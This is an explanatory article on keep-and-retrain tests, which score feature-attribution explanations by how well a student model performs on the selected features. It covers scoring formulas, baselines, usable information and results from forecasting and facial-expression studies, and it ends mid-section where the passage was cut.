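# Testing Explanations by Training a Student Model on the Features They Select

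## What is this test meant to measure?

Many machine-learning models predict well but give no reasons for their predictions. An explanation method takes such a model and one input and returns an explanation, usually a record of which parts of the input mattered to the prediction. Researchers have published many of these methods. Two of them can return conflicting explanations for the same model and input, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

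One way to test an explanation method is to train a new model on the features it selects. The evaluator runs the method over a whole dataset, keeps the features it ranks highest, hides the others, and trains the new model on the result. The model being explained is called the teacher, and the new one is the student. The evaluator then compares the student's performance with that of a model that had every feature, which gives the retained performance. If the student performs nearly as well, the method has found features that hold most of the information the task requires.

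### Feature attribution and the missing answer key

A feature is one piece of the input, such as a column in a table, a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that the number can describe the feature's contribution to the prediction for one sample or to the model as a whole.

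Suppose that a bank's model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default. Its average estimate over all applicants is 0.40, and for one applicant it returns 0.82. A feature attribution for that applicant might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | 4 | +0.30 |
| Existing debt | 18,000 euros | +0.15 |
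| Yearly income | 31,000 euros | −0.05 |
| Age of the account | 2 years | +0.02 |
| Postcode area | North | 0.00 |

The attributions here add up to 0.42, the gap between this applicant and the average. Only some methods guarantee that the attributions add up to this gap. An evaluator using the top two features would keep late payments and debt and hide the other three.

The bank will eventually learn whether the applicant repaid, so it can check the prediction. It cannot check the table in the same way because it has no record of what the prediction depended on inside the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that with such a record nobody would need to estimate importance. Human judgment is a poor substitute. If the table had given postcode the highest number, a loan officer might have found the explanation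 absurd, but the explanation should look odd if the model really did depend on postcode. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot tell from an odd explanation whether the method failed or the model is flawed.

Artificial data partly solve this problem, because a researcher who writes the rule that generates the labels knows which features determine them. But the rule describes the data and only indirectly the model, which may have learned another way to produce the right labels.

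### Hiding features from the teacher

The cheapest check does without an answer key. The evaluator hides some features, runs the teacher again and sees how far its output moves. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, set out two standard forms of it for text. Both compute the same difference,

$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x')_{\hat{y}}$$

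where $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ is the teacher's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$ for the input $x$, and $x'$ is that input with some features replaced by an uninformative value. For the metric called Sufficiency, $x'$ retains only the top-ranked features, between 5% and 50% of the words, and a small difference counts in the explanation's favour. For Comprehensiveness, $x'$ loses the top-ranked features and retains between 50% and 95% of the words, and a large difference is the good result. If the bank's model still returned 0.79 for the applicant with only late payments and debt in place, the Sufficiency score would be 0.82 − 0.79 = 0.03.

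This family of checks is popular, and Dembinsky and colleagues count 75 sources that proposed some version of it. Its well-known weakness is that a hidden feature needs a stand-in, such as the column's average, a grey pixel or a blank token, and inputs full of stand-ins look unlike anything in the teacher's training data. This difference between training and test inputs, called a distribution shift, can change the output by itself.

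Hooker and colleagues tested an image classifier of the widely used ResNet-50 design. It reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Training on damaged images therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost, so the original network's drop alone would greatly overstate how much information the images had lost.

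Hase and colleagues share the worry but think this argument does too little to support it. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the change in features unambiguously caused the change in prediction. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model. They object instead that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on arbitrary details of how it was trained, such as its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the evaluator swaps the word for a blank token and compares the two outputs. The blank token never occurred in training, so the model had no data for learning what to output for it, yet every explanation depends on that output.

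### Training a new model on the altered data

Both versions of the complaint suggest the same remedy, which is to train a model on altered inputs before measuring its performance on them. The evaluator hides features in every training and test example, then trains a model from scratch on the altered training set. Training and test inputs then come from similar distributions, and the model can learn that the value replacing the hidden features carries no information.

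A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why retraining matters. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and took the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Then they removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and they began removing the useful ones.

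Hooker and colleagues' procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), hides the top-ranked features, retrains the model on the rest, and counts a large drop in performance as success. They used it to argue that many popular attribution methods do no better than a random ranking, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes it as widely adopted for benchmarking such methods. The test with a student instead keeps the top-ranked features, hides the rest, and counts a small drop as success, so it is also called keep-and-retrain.

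Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the evaluator scores a different model from the one the explanations were about, even though the architecture is the same. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by changing how the teacher is trained. They add to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its words hidden at random, so that the teacher learns to handle inputs with missing words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. The explanations and the evaluation then apply to the same model, but the method can't be used to assess explanations of an existing teacher that cannot be retrained.

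### Two senses of "knowledge distillation"

Dembinsky and colleagues describe the student test as using explanations for "knowledge distillation". The name can mislead, because distillation in its ordinary sense does not involve selecting features. Boix-Adserà defines it in *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates the original.

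The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learns from the teacher's full set of output probabilities, which say more than the bare answer does. The probabilities for a handwritten 2, for instance, also indicate whether it looks more like a 3 or a 7. Since a confident teacher makes these side-probabilities minute, Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called the temperature, $T$. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for class $i$, the probability becomes

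$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

and a higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. The student trains to match these "soft targets" at the same temperature. Where true labels exist, it can also train on them as a second objective, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave that objective considerably less weight.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained without a teacher made 146 test errors. It made 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets of a larger network, the teacher, which itself made 67. In another trial, the student's training images included no 3s, but it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a correction to its bias for that digit. In both trials, the teacher passed on information through its outputs, and the student saw whole images.

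In the student test, "distillation" has a looser meaning. The student may train on the true labels and receive only the choice of features from the teacher, not its outputs. For example, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, built a forecasting network that learns an importance score for each input variable along with its predictions. To check the scores, they retrained models on only the top-scoring half of the variables and compared the errors with those of models that had the full data. They did not match soft targets. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) had already widened the term to cover any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model into a convenient one, but even that definition fits awkwardly, since the student in the test need not be smaller or faster than its teacher.

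The test uses a student model only to score explanations, and an evaluator can discard the student afterward. It is easy to confuse with work that combines explanations with ordinary distillation to produce a better student. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, train a student on the teacher's explanations as well as its predictions, and report that it substantially outperforms ordinary distilled students of similar complexity. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) describes a training objective that rewards the student for producing explanations similar to the teacher's, and reports gains in accuracy and in agreement between the two models.

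### Informativeness and faithfulness

Informativeness is how well the selected features allow a model to predict the target, on average over a dataset. It depends on the features and the target, so a model that has never had contact with the teacher can reveal it. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reflects what a particular teacher used, and that teacher may have ignored highly informative features.

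In the loan example, the bank's model might depend on postcode while the explanation method gives the highest score to income. If income predicts default as well as postcode does, a student given only income will perform well even though the explanation is wrong.

Tan and colleagues report a similar result from real measurements. They use distillation for a different purpose, to turn a neural network into a simple additive model that explains it. They score these explanation models on accuracy, which is how well they predict the true labels, and on fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the teacher's outputs. On a dataset of pneumonia patients, an explanation model based on Shapley values (a method from game theory for dividing credit among features) predicted the outcome about as well as one of their additive students. The Shapley model scored 82.31 and the student 82.24, on a scale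 where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. But the Shapley model reproduced the teacher's outputs less closely, with an error of 0.46 against the student's 0.35. Even fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness, because two models can produce the same output in different ways.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image explanations, makes the same distinction between the two kinds of check. Hiding features from the teacher measures that particular model, whereas retraining is more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. Hase and colleagues raise a related concern that scores from any separately trained evaluation model may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task.

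The DFKI review's classification of these tests doesn't quite match its description of them. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 sources into 41 groups, and they put keep-and-retrain together with ROAR in group 36, "Retrained Model Evaluation". Of the group's 10 references, three follow the removal strategy and seven, including Guo and colleagues, train a new model on the features that an explanation marks as important. (The reviewers counted works that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people use these tests.) They file the group under "Fidelity", their heading for metrics of whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. But they also write that neither strategy directly assesses the explanation of a specific instance, and that both measure the "average informativeness" of the features a method selects. "Average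 informativeness" is the more accurate label, because the features a teacher uses aren't guaranteed to be the ones that carry the most information about the target.

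## How is the test carried out, and how is the score computed?

Retained performance compares two trained models, so it depends on how the evaluator trains them and what each one receives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, says only that a faithful attribution "should still allow the model to learn". It doesn't specify which features count as the top ones, what replaces the others, or how much learning is enough. The full procedure has eight steps.

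1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and train the teacher on the training set.
2. Run the explanation method on the teacher's predictions.
3. Rank the features by their scores, either once for the whole dataset or separately for each instance.
4. Keep the top $k$ features and hide the rest.
5. Apply this selection to all three sets to build a reduced copy of the data.
6. Train the student from random starting weights on the reduced training set.
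7. Measure the student's performance on the reduced test set.
8. Repeat for several values of $k$ and several random seeds, and run the same procedure on baseline selections.

### One list of features, or one per instance

For global selection, the evaluator combines many explanations into one list, for example by averaging the size of each feature's attributions over the training instances, and then keeps the same $k$ features for every instance. For instance-wise selection, the evaluator keeps the features ranked highest by each instance's own explanation, which might be late payments and debt for one loan applicant and income and postcode for another.

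Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, write the selection for an input $x$ as a mask

$$M = e_k(f, x) \in \{0,1\}^d$$

where $f$ is the teacher and $d$ is the number of features. The mask has a 1 for each of the top $k$ features and a 0 for each of the others. Global selection is the special case in which $M$ is the same for every $x$.

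If a global list scores well, its columns suffice for the applicants as a group. But averaging can hide a column that matters greatly for a few of them. Suppose 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy, and the teacher relies heavily on the bankruptcy column only for them. The column's average attribution will be small, so a short global list will leave it out. Instance-wise selection would keep it for those applicants.

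The evaluator must choose the global list of features before using the test set. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows, two equally common labels and 1,000 columns of coin flips. By chance, the best of those columns will match the label in about 66 rows. A teacher trained on all 100 rows is likely to rely on that column, and a good explanation method will then rank it highly. If the evaluator splits the rows into training and test halves only after this, the chance match will appear in both. The student will learn it from the training half and score about 0.66 on the test half, although its accuracy on new data would be 0.50.

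Keeping the test rows away from the teacher prevents the worst form of this problem. Averaging the explanations over test rows is a milder form of the same mistake, because it fits the list to the inputs the student will be tested on. An evaluator can also bring the problem back by trying several lists, or several values of $k$, and reporting whichever does best on the test set instead of using the validation set to choose.

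The rule about leaving test inputs unchanged does not work for instance-wise selection, because giving the student complete test inputs would bring back the distribution shift. No stored list specifies which columns to hide for a new applicant, so the evaluator has to run the teacher and the explanation method on that applicant first. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, count this extra work among the main drawbacks of retraining. Retraining requires explanations for the training, validation and test sets, whereas hiding features from the teacher requires them for the test set at most.

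For test instances, the evaluator should explain the class that the teacher predicts, because explaining the true class would let the test label influence which features the student receives. The pattern of kept features can still reveal the answer (mask leakage), because the teacher processes the complete input before the student gets its reduced copy.

Another mismatch can arise because the teacher may have memorised some of the training rows, so its explanations for those rows can differ in character from its explanations for new ones. One remedy is to split the training set into parts and, for each part, explain the predictions of a copy of the teacher trained on the other parts, but the evaluator is then explaining several teachers instead of one.

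### Signed scores or magnitudes

Attributions can be negative, so features can be ranked by signed score, which favors features that support the predicted class, or by magnitude, which favors features that moved the output most in either direction. In the loan example, income had an attribution of −0.05 and the age of the account +0.02. With $k = 3$, both rankings keep late payments and debt, but the signed ranking adds the age of the account and the ranking by magnitude adds income.

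Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise the teacher's raw score for the predicted class and still receive a negative attribution. This happens when the feature raises the scores of rival classes by more, since the class probabilities must add up to 1. A negative attribution therefore does not mean that a feature is useless, or even that it counts as evidence against the class.

Some methods produce scores with no sign, so the evaluator cannot choose whether to use it. For example, Hooker and colleagues included variants that square the attributions or take their variance over noisy copies of the input. Cai and colleagues object to ranking such methods alongside signed ones, because the comparison mixes the quality of the explanations with the effect of dropping the sign.

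### What replaces a hidden feature

After a global selection, the evaluator can delete the hidden columns and train a student with $k$ inputs. Instance-wise selection rarely allows this. Each row lacks different columns, and most models expect a given column always to arrive in the same position. The evaluator therefore puts a substitute value in each gap. If the substitute is zero, the student's input is

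$$x' = M \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the input entry by entry.

Dembinsky and colleagues list many other substitutes, including a fixed mean, random noise, a blurred version of the surrounding image and a value drawn from the same feature elsewhere in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues used the average value of each colour channel. If the substitute is a constant that never occurs naturally, the student can detect exactly which features are missing and, as Rong and colleagues point out, reconstruct the whole mask. Realistic random values conceal the mask better, but the student may treat them as real data.

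Many attribution methods measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline input that represents the feature's absence. Cai and colleagues argue that the values substituted for hidden features should match this baseline. The benchmark by Hooker and colleagues does not meet this standard when it tests Integrated Gradients, which adds up the teacher's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline image but filled the hidden pixels with the channel average.

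The evaluator also decides what counts as one feature. For images, Dembinsky and colleagues found studies that perturbed single pixels, cells of a fixed grid, and superpixels, which are patches that follow the contours of the image. This choice affects how hard the test is, because a tenth of the pixels scattered across a photograph can still suggest the outline of everything in it, while a single patch of the same area may miss the object. Scores at the same $k$ are comparable only when the features are of the same kind.

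### The student's target, design and repetitions

The student can train on the true labels or on the teacher's outputs. With true labels, the test measures how informative the selected features are about the task, while with the teacher's outputs it measures how well they predict the teacher's behaviour, including its errors. If the bank's model wrongly turns down reliable applicants from one postcode, postcode will help a student trained on the model's decisions but not one trained on repayment records. The model given all features needs the same target as the student, because otherwise a difference in their scores could come from the targets rather than the features.

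Hooker et al. and Cai et al. both gave the retrained model the teacher's architecture. When the target is the true labels, this lets the evaluator use the teacher's own test performance as the full-feature reference. An evaluator who prefers a different student, such as a small decision tree, should train a second tree on all the features as the reference. Dividing the small tree's accuracy by a large network's would lower the explanations' score because of the tree's limitations.

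Training also involves chance, because two students with identical data but different starting weights reach slightly different accuracies. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, students received a tenth of the pixels of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy over five runs was 83.86% with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients and 83.45% with pixels chosen by SmoothGrad, which averages the teacher's sensitivities over noisy copies of an image. The standard deviations were 1.10 and 0.59 points, so the 0.41-point gap is too small to favor either method. Repeating the student's training doesn't measure all of the uncertainty, since a second teacher might have produced different explanations.

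The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of attribution methods, removal levels and repetitions. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports a removal test with eight methods, five levels and three repetitions, or 120 runs. The network was small and the images measured 32 by 32 pixels, yet the paper gives the number of runs as the reason for using only one dataset. Hooker and colleagues built 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. Variants that need less computation fine-tune the teacher instead of training a student from scratch.

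### From accuracy to a score

Let $P_k$ be the student's performance with the $k$ selected features, $R_k$ the average performance of students with $k$ random features, and $P_{\text{full}}$ the performance with all features. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better, three simple scores are

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P_k}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{gain} = P_k - R_k, \qquad \text{gap closed} = \frac{P_k - R_k}{P_{\text{full}} - R_k}$$

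In an invented example, a model given all 20 columns of a dataset reaches an accuracy of 0.90. Students given five random columns average 0.72, and a student given the five columns that the explanation method selects reaches 0.87. The ratio of that student's accuracy to the full model's is 0.87 / 0.90 = 0.97. The gain over random columns is 0.15 out of a possible 0.18, so the selection closes 0.83 of the gap between random columns and all 20. The ratio makes the selection look better because it also counts the 0.72 that students reach on average with random columns.

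This credit can be very large when features overlap in content. A method that kept a random tenth of the pixels would have a ratio of 0.83, based on the accuracies that Hooker and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

Cai and colleagues found the same effect with real explanation methods. The table gives accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels hidden. The last two columns follow from the formulas above. The plain gradient is the teacher's sensitivity to each pixel, and STL10 is another set of photographs.

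| Dataset and method | All pixels | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Integrated Gradients | 94.43 | 63.34 | 83.86 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| STL10, Integrated Gradients | 80.91 | 60.19 | 71.99 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| STL10, plain gradient | 80.91 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

On STL10, the plain gradient retained three quarters of the full accuracy but chose pixels no better than chance. The two results for Integrated Gradients have the same ratio to full accuracy but close different shares of the gap between random selection and full accuracy.

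The gap closed becomes unstable as $k$ approaches the total number of features, because random selections then perform almost as well as the full model and the denominator shrinks towards zero. If 15 random columns give an accuracy of 0.87 in the 20-column example, the remaining gap is only 0.03, and a change of 0.01 in the student's accuracy would move the score by about 0.33. It is safer to report the three underlying accuracies along with any score computed from them.

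A single value of $k$ can also favour one method by accident, so evaluators often plot performance against $k$ and summarise the curve by the area under it. With measurements at $k_0 < k_1 < \dots < k_m$, joined by straight lines, the area divided by the width of the range is

$$A = \frac{1}{k_m - k_0} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} (k_{i+1} - k_i)\,\frac{P_{k_i} + P_{k_{i+1}}}{2}$$

The score, the area under the curve, is the student's average performance over the range of $k$. Suppose that the selected columns give accuracies of 0.87, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 at $k$ = 5, 10, 15 and 20, while random columns give 0.72, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.90. The averages are 0.89 and 0.83. All the curves meet at $k = 20$, where nothing is hidden, so including large values of $k$ makes the methods look more alike. Methods whose curves cross can also have equal areas. For example, one method might be the best at finding three essential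 columns and another the best at finding ten useful ones.

### Which baselines are needed

The random baseline needs to match the form of the selection. For a global list, the evaluator draws several random lists and averages the results, because a single list may happen to contain the best columns. For instance-wise selection, each instance should get its own random mask, as in the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues.

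A baseline with no features is informative and takes little compute. If 60% of the bank's applicants repay, a model that always predicts repayment has an accuracy of 0.60. A student accuracy close to that level indicates that the student has learned almost nothing, even if the ratio looks good.

An ordinary feature-selection method is a stronger baseline than random features. It ranks the columns by how well they predict the label in the training data, for instance by their correlation with it, without using the teacher. In the 20-column example, suppose that a ranking by correlation picks five columns and a student trained on them reaches 0.88. The explanation method's 0.87 is still far above the score for random features, but a slightly better set could have been found without access to the teacher. The student's accuracy is then no evidence that the explanations contain information specific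 to the teacher. It doesn't show that they are wrong either, since a well-trained teacher may depend on the same columns that correlate best with the label.

Ordinary feature selection can be impractical for images. Hooker and colleagues note that recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly retrains a model and discards the least useful feature, would require a new model for each removed pixel. They instead used a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to pixels on edges, as a control that ignores the teacher. They think any explanation method should at least beat both this filter and random selection.

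Dembinsky and colleagues describe another control, in which the evaluator compares the results with those of models trained on random labels. If explanations of such a model select features that are just as useful to a student, the explanation method is probably responding to visible structure in the inputs rather than to anything a teacher learned about the task.

### A lower bound on mutual information

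If the student outputs probabilities and the evaluator records its log loss, the score can also be interpreted using information theory. The log loss on one instance is $-\log_2 q(y \mid x')$, where $q(y \mid x')$ is the probability the student gave to the correct answer $y$. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits.

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the target before anyone sees a feature. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X')$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the student's input $X'$ is known, and the mutual information is the difference between them:

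$$I(X'; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X')$$

No student can have an expected log loss below $H(Y \mid X')$. If $p$ denotes the true conditional probabilities, the loss splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X')] = H(Y \mid X') + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Replacing $H(Y \mid X')$ with the student's loss can therefore only make the difference smaller:

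$$I(X'; Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X')]$$

Suppose 40% of the bank's applicants default, so $H(Y)$ is 0.97 bits. If a student with two features has an expected log loss of 0.60 bits, its input carries at least 0.37 bits of information about default. The evaluator has to estimate the loss on held-out data, because a student can get a low loss on its training rows by memorising them. The held-out estimate still has sampling error.

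A low loss proves that the information is present, but a high loss may mean only that the student failed to find it. An overconfident student can even have a loss above $H(Y)$, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless. The bound also applies to everything in the student's input, so if the substitute values reveal the mask, some of the 0.37 bits may come from the mask rather than from the values of the selected features.

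Accuracy is only a rough measure of how much information the selected features carry about the label. Rong and colleagues analyse retraining tests using mutual information, and they point out that it sets upper and lower bounds on the best attainable accuracy but does not determine it. For example, with two equally common classes, if the input carries half a bit of information about the label, the best accuracy can be anywhere from 0.75 to about 0.89. Two selections can therefore carry the same amount of information but lead to different accuracies, even with students that predict as well as possible.

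### Usable information and the choice of student

A real student is limited by its design, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this limit into the definition of information. The definition starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models the observer may use. Each model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the target, and can also make a prediction $f[\varnothing]$ with no input. The family must allow the observer to ignore the input and give the same prediction every time.

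Xu and colleagues then define two entropies as the lowest expected log loss that any model in the family can approach, with the input and without it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

Usable information, which they call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction that the input makes possible:

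$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the input and the target are independent. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, it equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed error variance, it equals the variance of the target multiplied by the best attainable $R^2$, the share of variance explained. An evaluator who reports the $R^2$ of a linear student is therefore estimating a form of usable information.

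For classification, suppose that the family can output any fixed set of class probabilities when it has no input, as most classifiers can. Then $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ equals $H(Y)$, and for any student $q$ from the family,

$$H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X')] \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(X' \to Y) \;\le\; I(X'; Y)$$

The first two quantities differ because training is imperfect, and a better-trained student of the same design would come closer to the limit. The second and third differ because of the student's design.

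Xu and colleagues use the standard example of a message and its encrypted version, where the public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover one from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But a model that can read ordinary language and can't decrypt can extract almost no information about the label from the encrypted text. Decryption therefore increases usable information, even though no processing of an input can increase its mutual information with the label.

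The same thing can happen with only a few columns. Suppose columns A and B are independent coin flips and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Column C matches the label 70% of the time, and column D is noise. One explanation method selects A and B, and another selects C and D. Together A and B determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of information about it, while C and D carry only 0.12 bits. A small decision tree can use the full bit, so with that student the first method scores far higher. A logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each column, so it can't use A and B, because neither predicts the label on its own. It can use the 0.12 bits in C, so with this student the second method scores higher. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding of the target can have high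 mutual information with it and still offer little that a given model can use.

A retained-performance score depends on the student's architecture, so changing the architecture may change the ranking of explanation methods. A simple way to check is to run the test with two quite different students. If the ranking reverses, the evaluator has no single ranking to report, but has learned something about how the selected features encode the answer.

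Choosing the most flexible student available is not a complete solution, because the evaluator has only a finite dataset. Xu and colleagues estimate usable information by fitting models to $N$ examples and averaging their log losses over the same examples. If every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the error of this estimate is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

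Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise in $N$ examples and is larger for more flexible families. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data. Testing on held-out data prevents memorised noise from being counted as information, but a flexible student with too few examples may still perform worse than a simple one.

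Usable information and a student's test accuracy are both averages over the whole dataset. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also gives a pointwise version of usable information for single instances, which can be negative, unlike the average.

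## What have studies found when they trained students on selected features?

Dembinsky and colleagues list seven studies for the student test, dating from 2019 to 2023. Going by their titles, most are about an application, such as forecasting, job interviews or card fraud, rather than how to evaluate explanations. In the earliest, Guo and colleagues found that their forecasting models lost little accuracy, and sometimes gained some, when half of the variables were removed. In *The Explanation Game*, a study of text classifiers that is not on the list, Treviso and Martins (2020) got a similar result with ten words from each film review.

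### Forecasting with half the variables

Guo and colleagues forecast hourly air pollution in Beijing, the output of a solar power plant in Italy, and the minute-by-minute temperature of a room. Each series came with 7 to 16 other variables, such as wind speed or humidity. The networks also received past values of the series they were forecasting.

Their network is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. An ordinary LSTM blends all the variables into one memory. This one keeps a separate memory for each variable, makes a forecast from each, and averages the forecasts with weights that it computes for every input. Once the true value $y$ is available, the share of the credit that goes to variable $n$ is

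$$q_n = \frac{w_n\, p_n(y)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y)}$$

where $w_n$ is the variable's weight and $p_n(y)$ is the probability density that its forecast gave to the true value. If two variables have equal weights and their forecasts gave densities of 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A variable's importance is its average share over the training examples, which gives one ranking for the whole dataset, so this is global selection.

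The importance score depends on the true value as well as the network, because the formula contains both. A variable scores higher when its own forecast is right. The method is therefore partly ordinary feature selection, and it would be surprising if a student trained on the features it chose did badly.

Guo and colleagues built two versions of the network. In IMV-Tensor, each variable's memory depends only on that variable, while in IMV-Full it can also depend on the others. They also tested two earlier forecasting networks that produce importance scores, DUAL and RETAIN. They retrained each network on the half of the variables that its own scores ranked highest. As a control, they retrained IMV-Tensor and IMV-Full on the half of the variables that correlated most strongly with the target.

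The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a forecasting error, first with all variables and then with half of them. Lower is better, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Network | Ranking | Air pollution | Solar output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor | Own scores | 24.29 → 24.12 | 156.32 → 157.64 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor | Correlation | 24.29 → 24.84 | 156.32 → 161.98 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
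| IMV-Full | Own scores | 24.47 → 24.32 | 157.32 → 162.14 | 0.015 → 0.015 |
| IMV-Full | Correlation | 24.47 → 25.14 | 157.32 → 165.04 | 0.015 → 0.016 |
| DUAL | Own scores | 25.31 → 25.09 | 163.29 → 171.30 | 0.019 → 0.026 |
| RETAIN | Own scores | 31.12 → 49.25 | 250.69 → 226.38 | 0.048 → 0.060 |

IMV-Tensor kept nearly all of its accuracy. Its error on solar output rose by less than 1%. Its error on air pollution fell by 0.17, but the standard error of the full-data figure was 0.45, so the drop is not evidence of a real improvement. Its error on room temperature also fell, by about twice the standard error of the change.

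DUAL and RETAIN are of limited use for judging the importance scores because they differ both as students and as sources of explanations, and a bad result could come from either. RETAIN already had the largest errors of the four networks on every dataset before anyone removed a variable. The correlation control is cleaner because it changes only the list of variables. The networks' own scores gave a lower error than correlation in all six comparisons, although for IMV-Full on room temperature the gap was no bigger than the standard error. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear relationships, which correlation misses. Correlation also scores each variable separately, so it can fill the list with variables that duplicate one another.

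Overlap between variables also affects how to interpret these results. Guo and colleagues found that their IMV-LSTM networks ranked air pressure highly on the pollution data. They note that pressure and dew point are correlated, and argue that pressure alone is enough for an accurate forecast. As with income and postcode in the loan example, a student needs only one of the two, whichever the teacher relied on.

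The main comparison does not include a model trained on a random half of the variables. The inputs include the target's own past values, which a random half would contain about half the time. A room's temperature changes little in a minute, so those values might give a good forecast by themselves. A model trained on almost any list that includes them could therefore retain some of the same accuracy.

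### Facial expressions, card fraud and the rest of the list

Schiller, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance-Based Data Masking*, used explanations to speed up training. Their teacher was an InceptionV3 image network trained on 269,118 photographs of faces to recognise emotions such as happiness and fear. The teacher's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was a modest 0.59 out of 1, compared with a published baseline of 0.58.

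They then applied the teacher to a second collection of about 35,000 faces. They used deep Taylor decomposition to attribute each of the teacher's predictions to individual pixels, set the irrelevant pixels to zero, and trained a new network on the masked images. This is instance-wise selection, since each face has its own mask. They report that the results suggest faster learning.

Schiller and colleagues masked only the training images and tested the student on complete ones, so their result is different from retained performance. They wanted the student to learn which parts of an image to use, and then to work without the masks. A student that did well might have used information in the pixels that the explanation had marked as irrelevant. The study belongs in the review's group of methods that retrain on selected features, but its final accuracy cannot show how much information those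 features hold.

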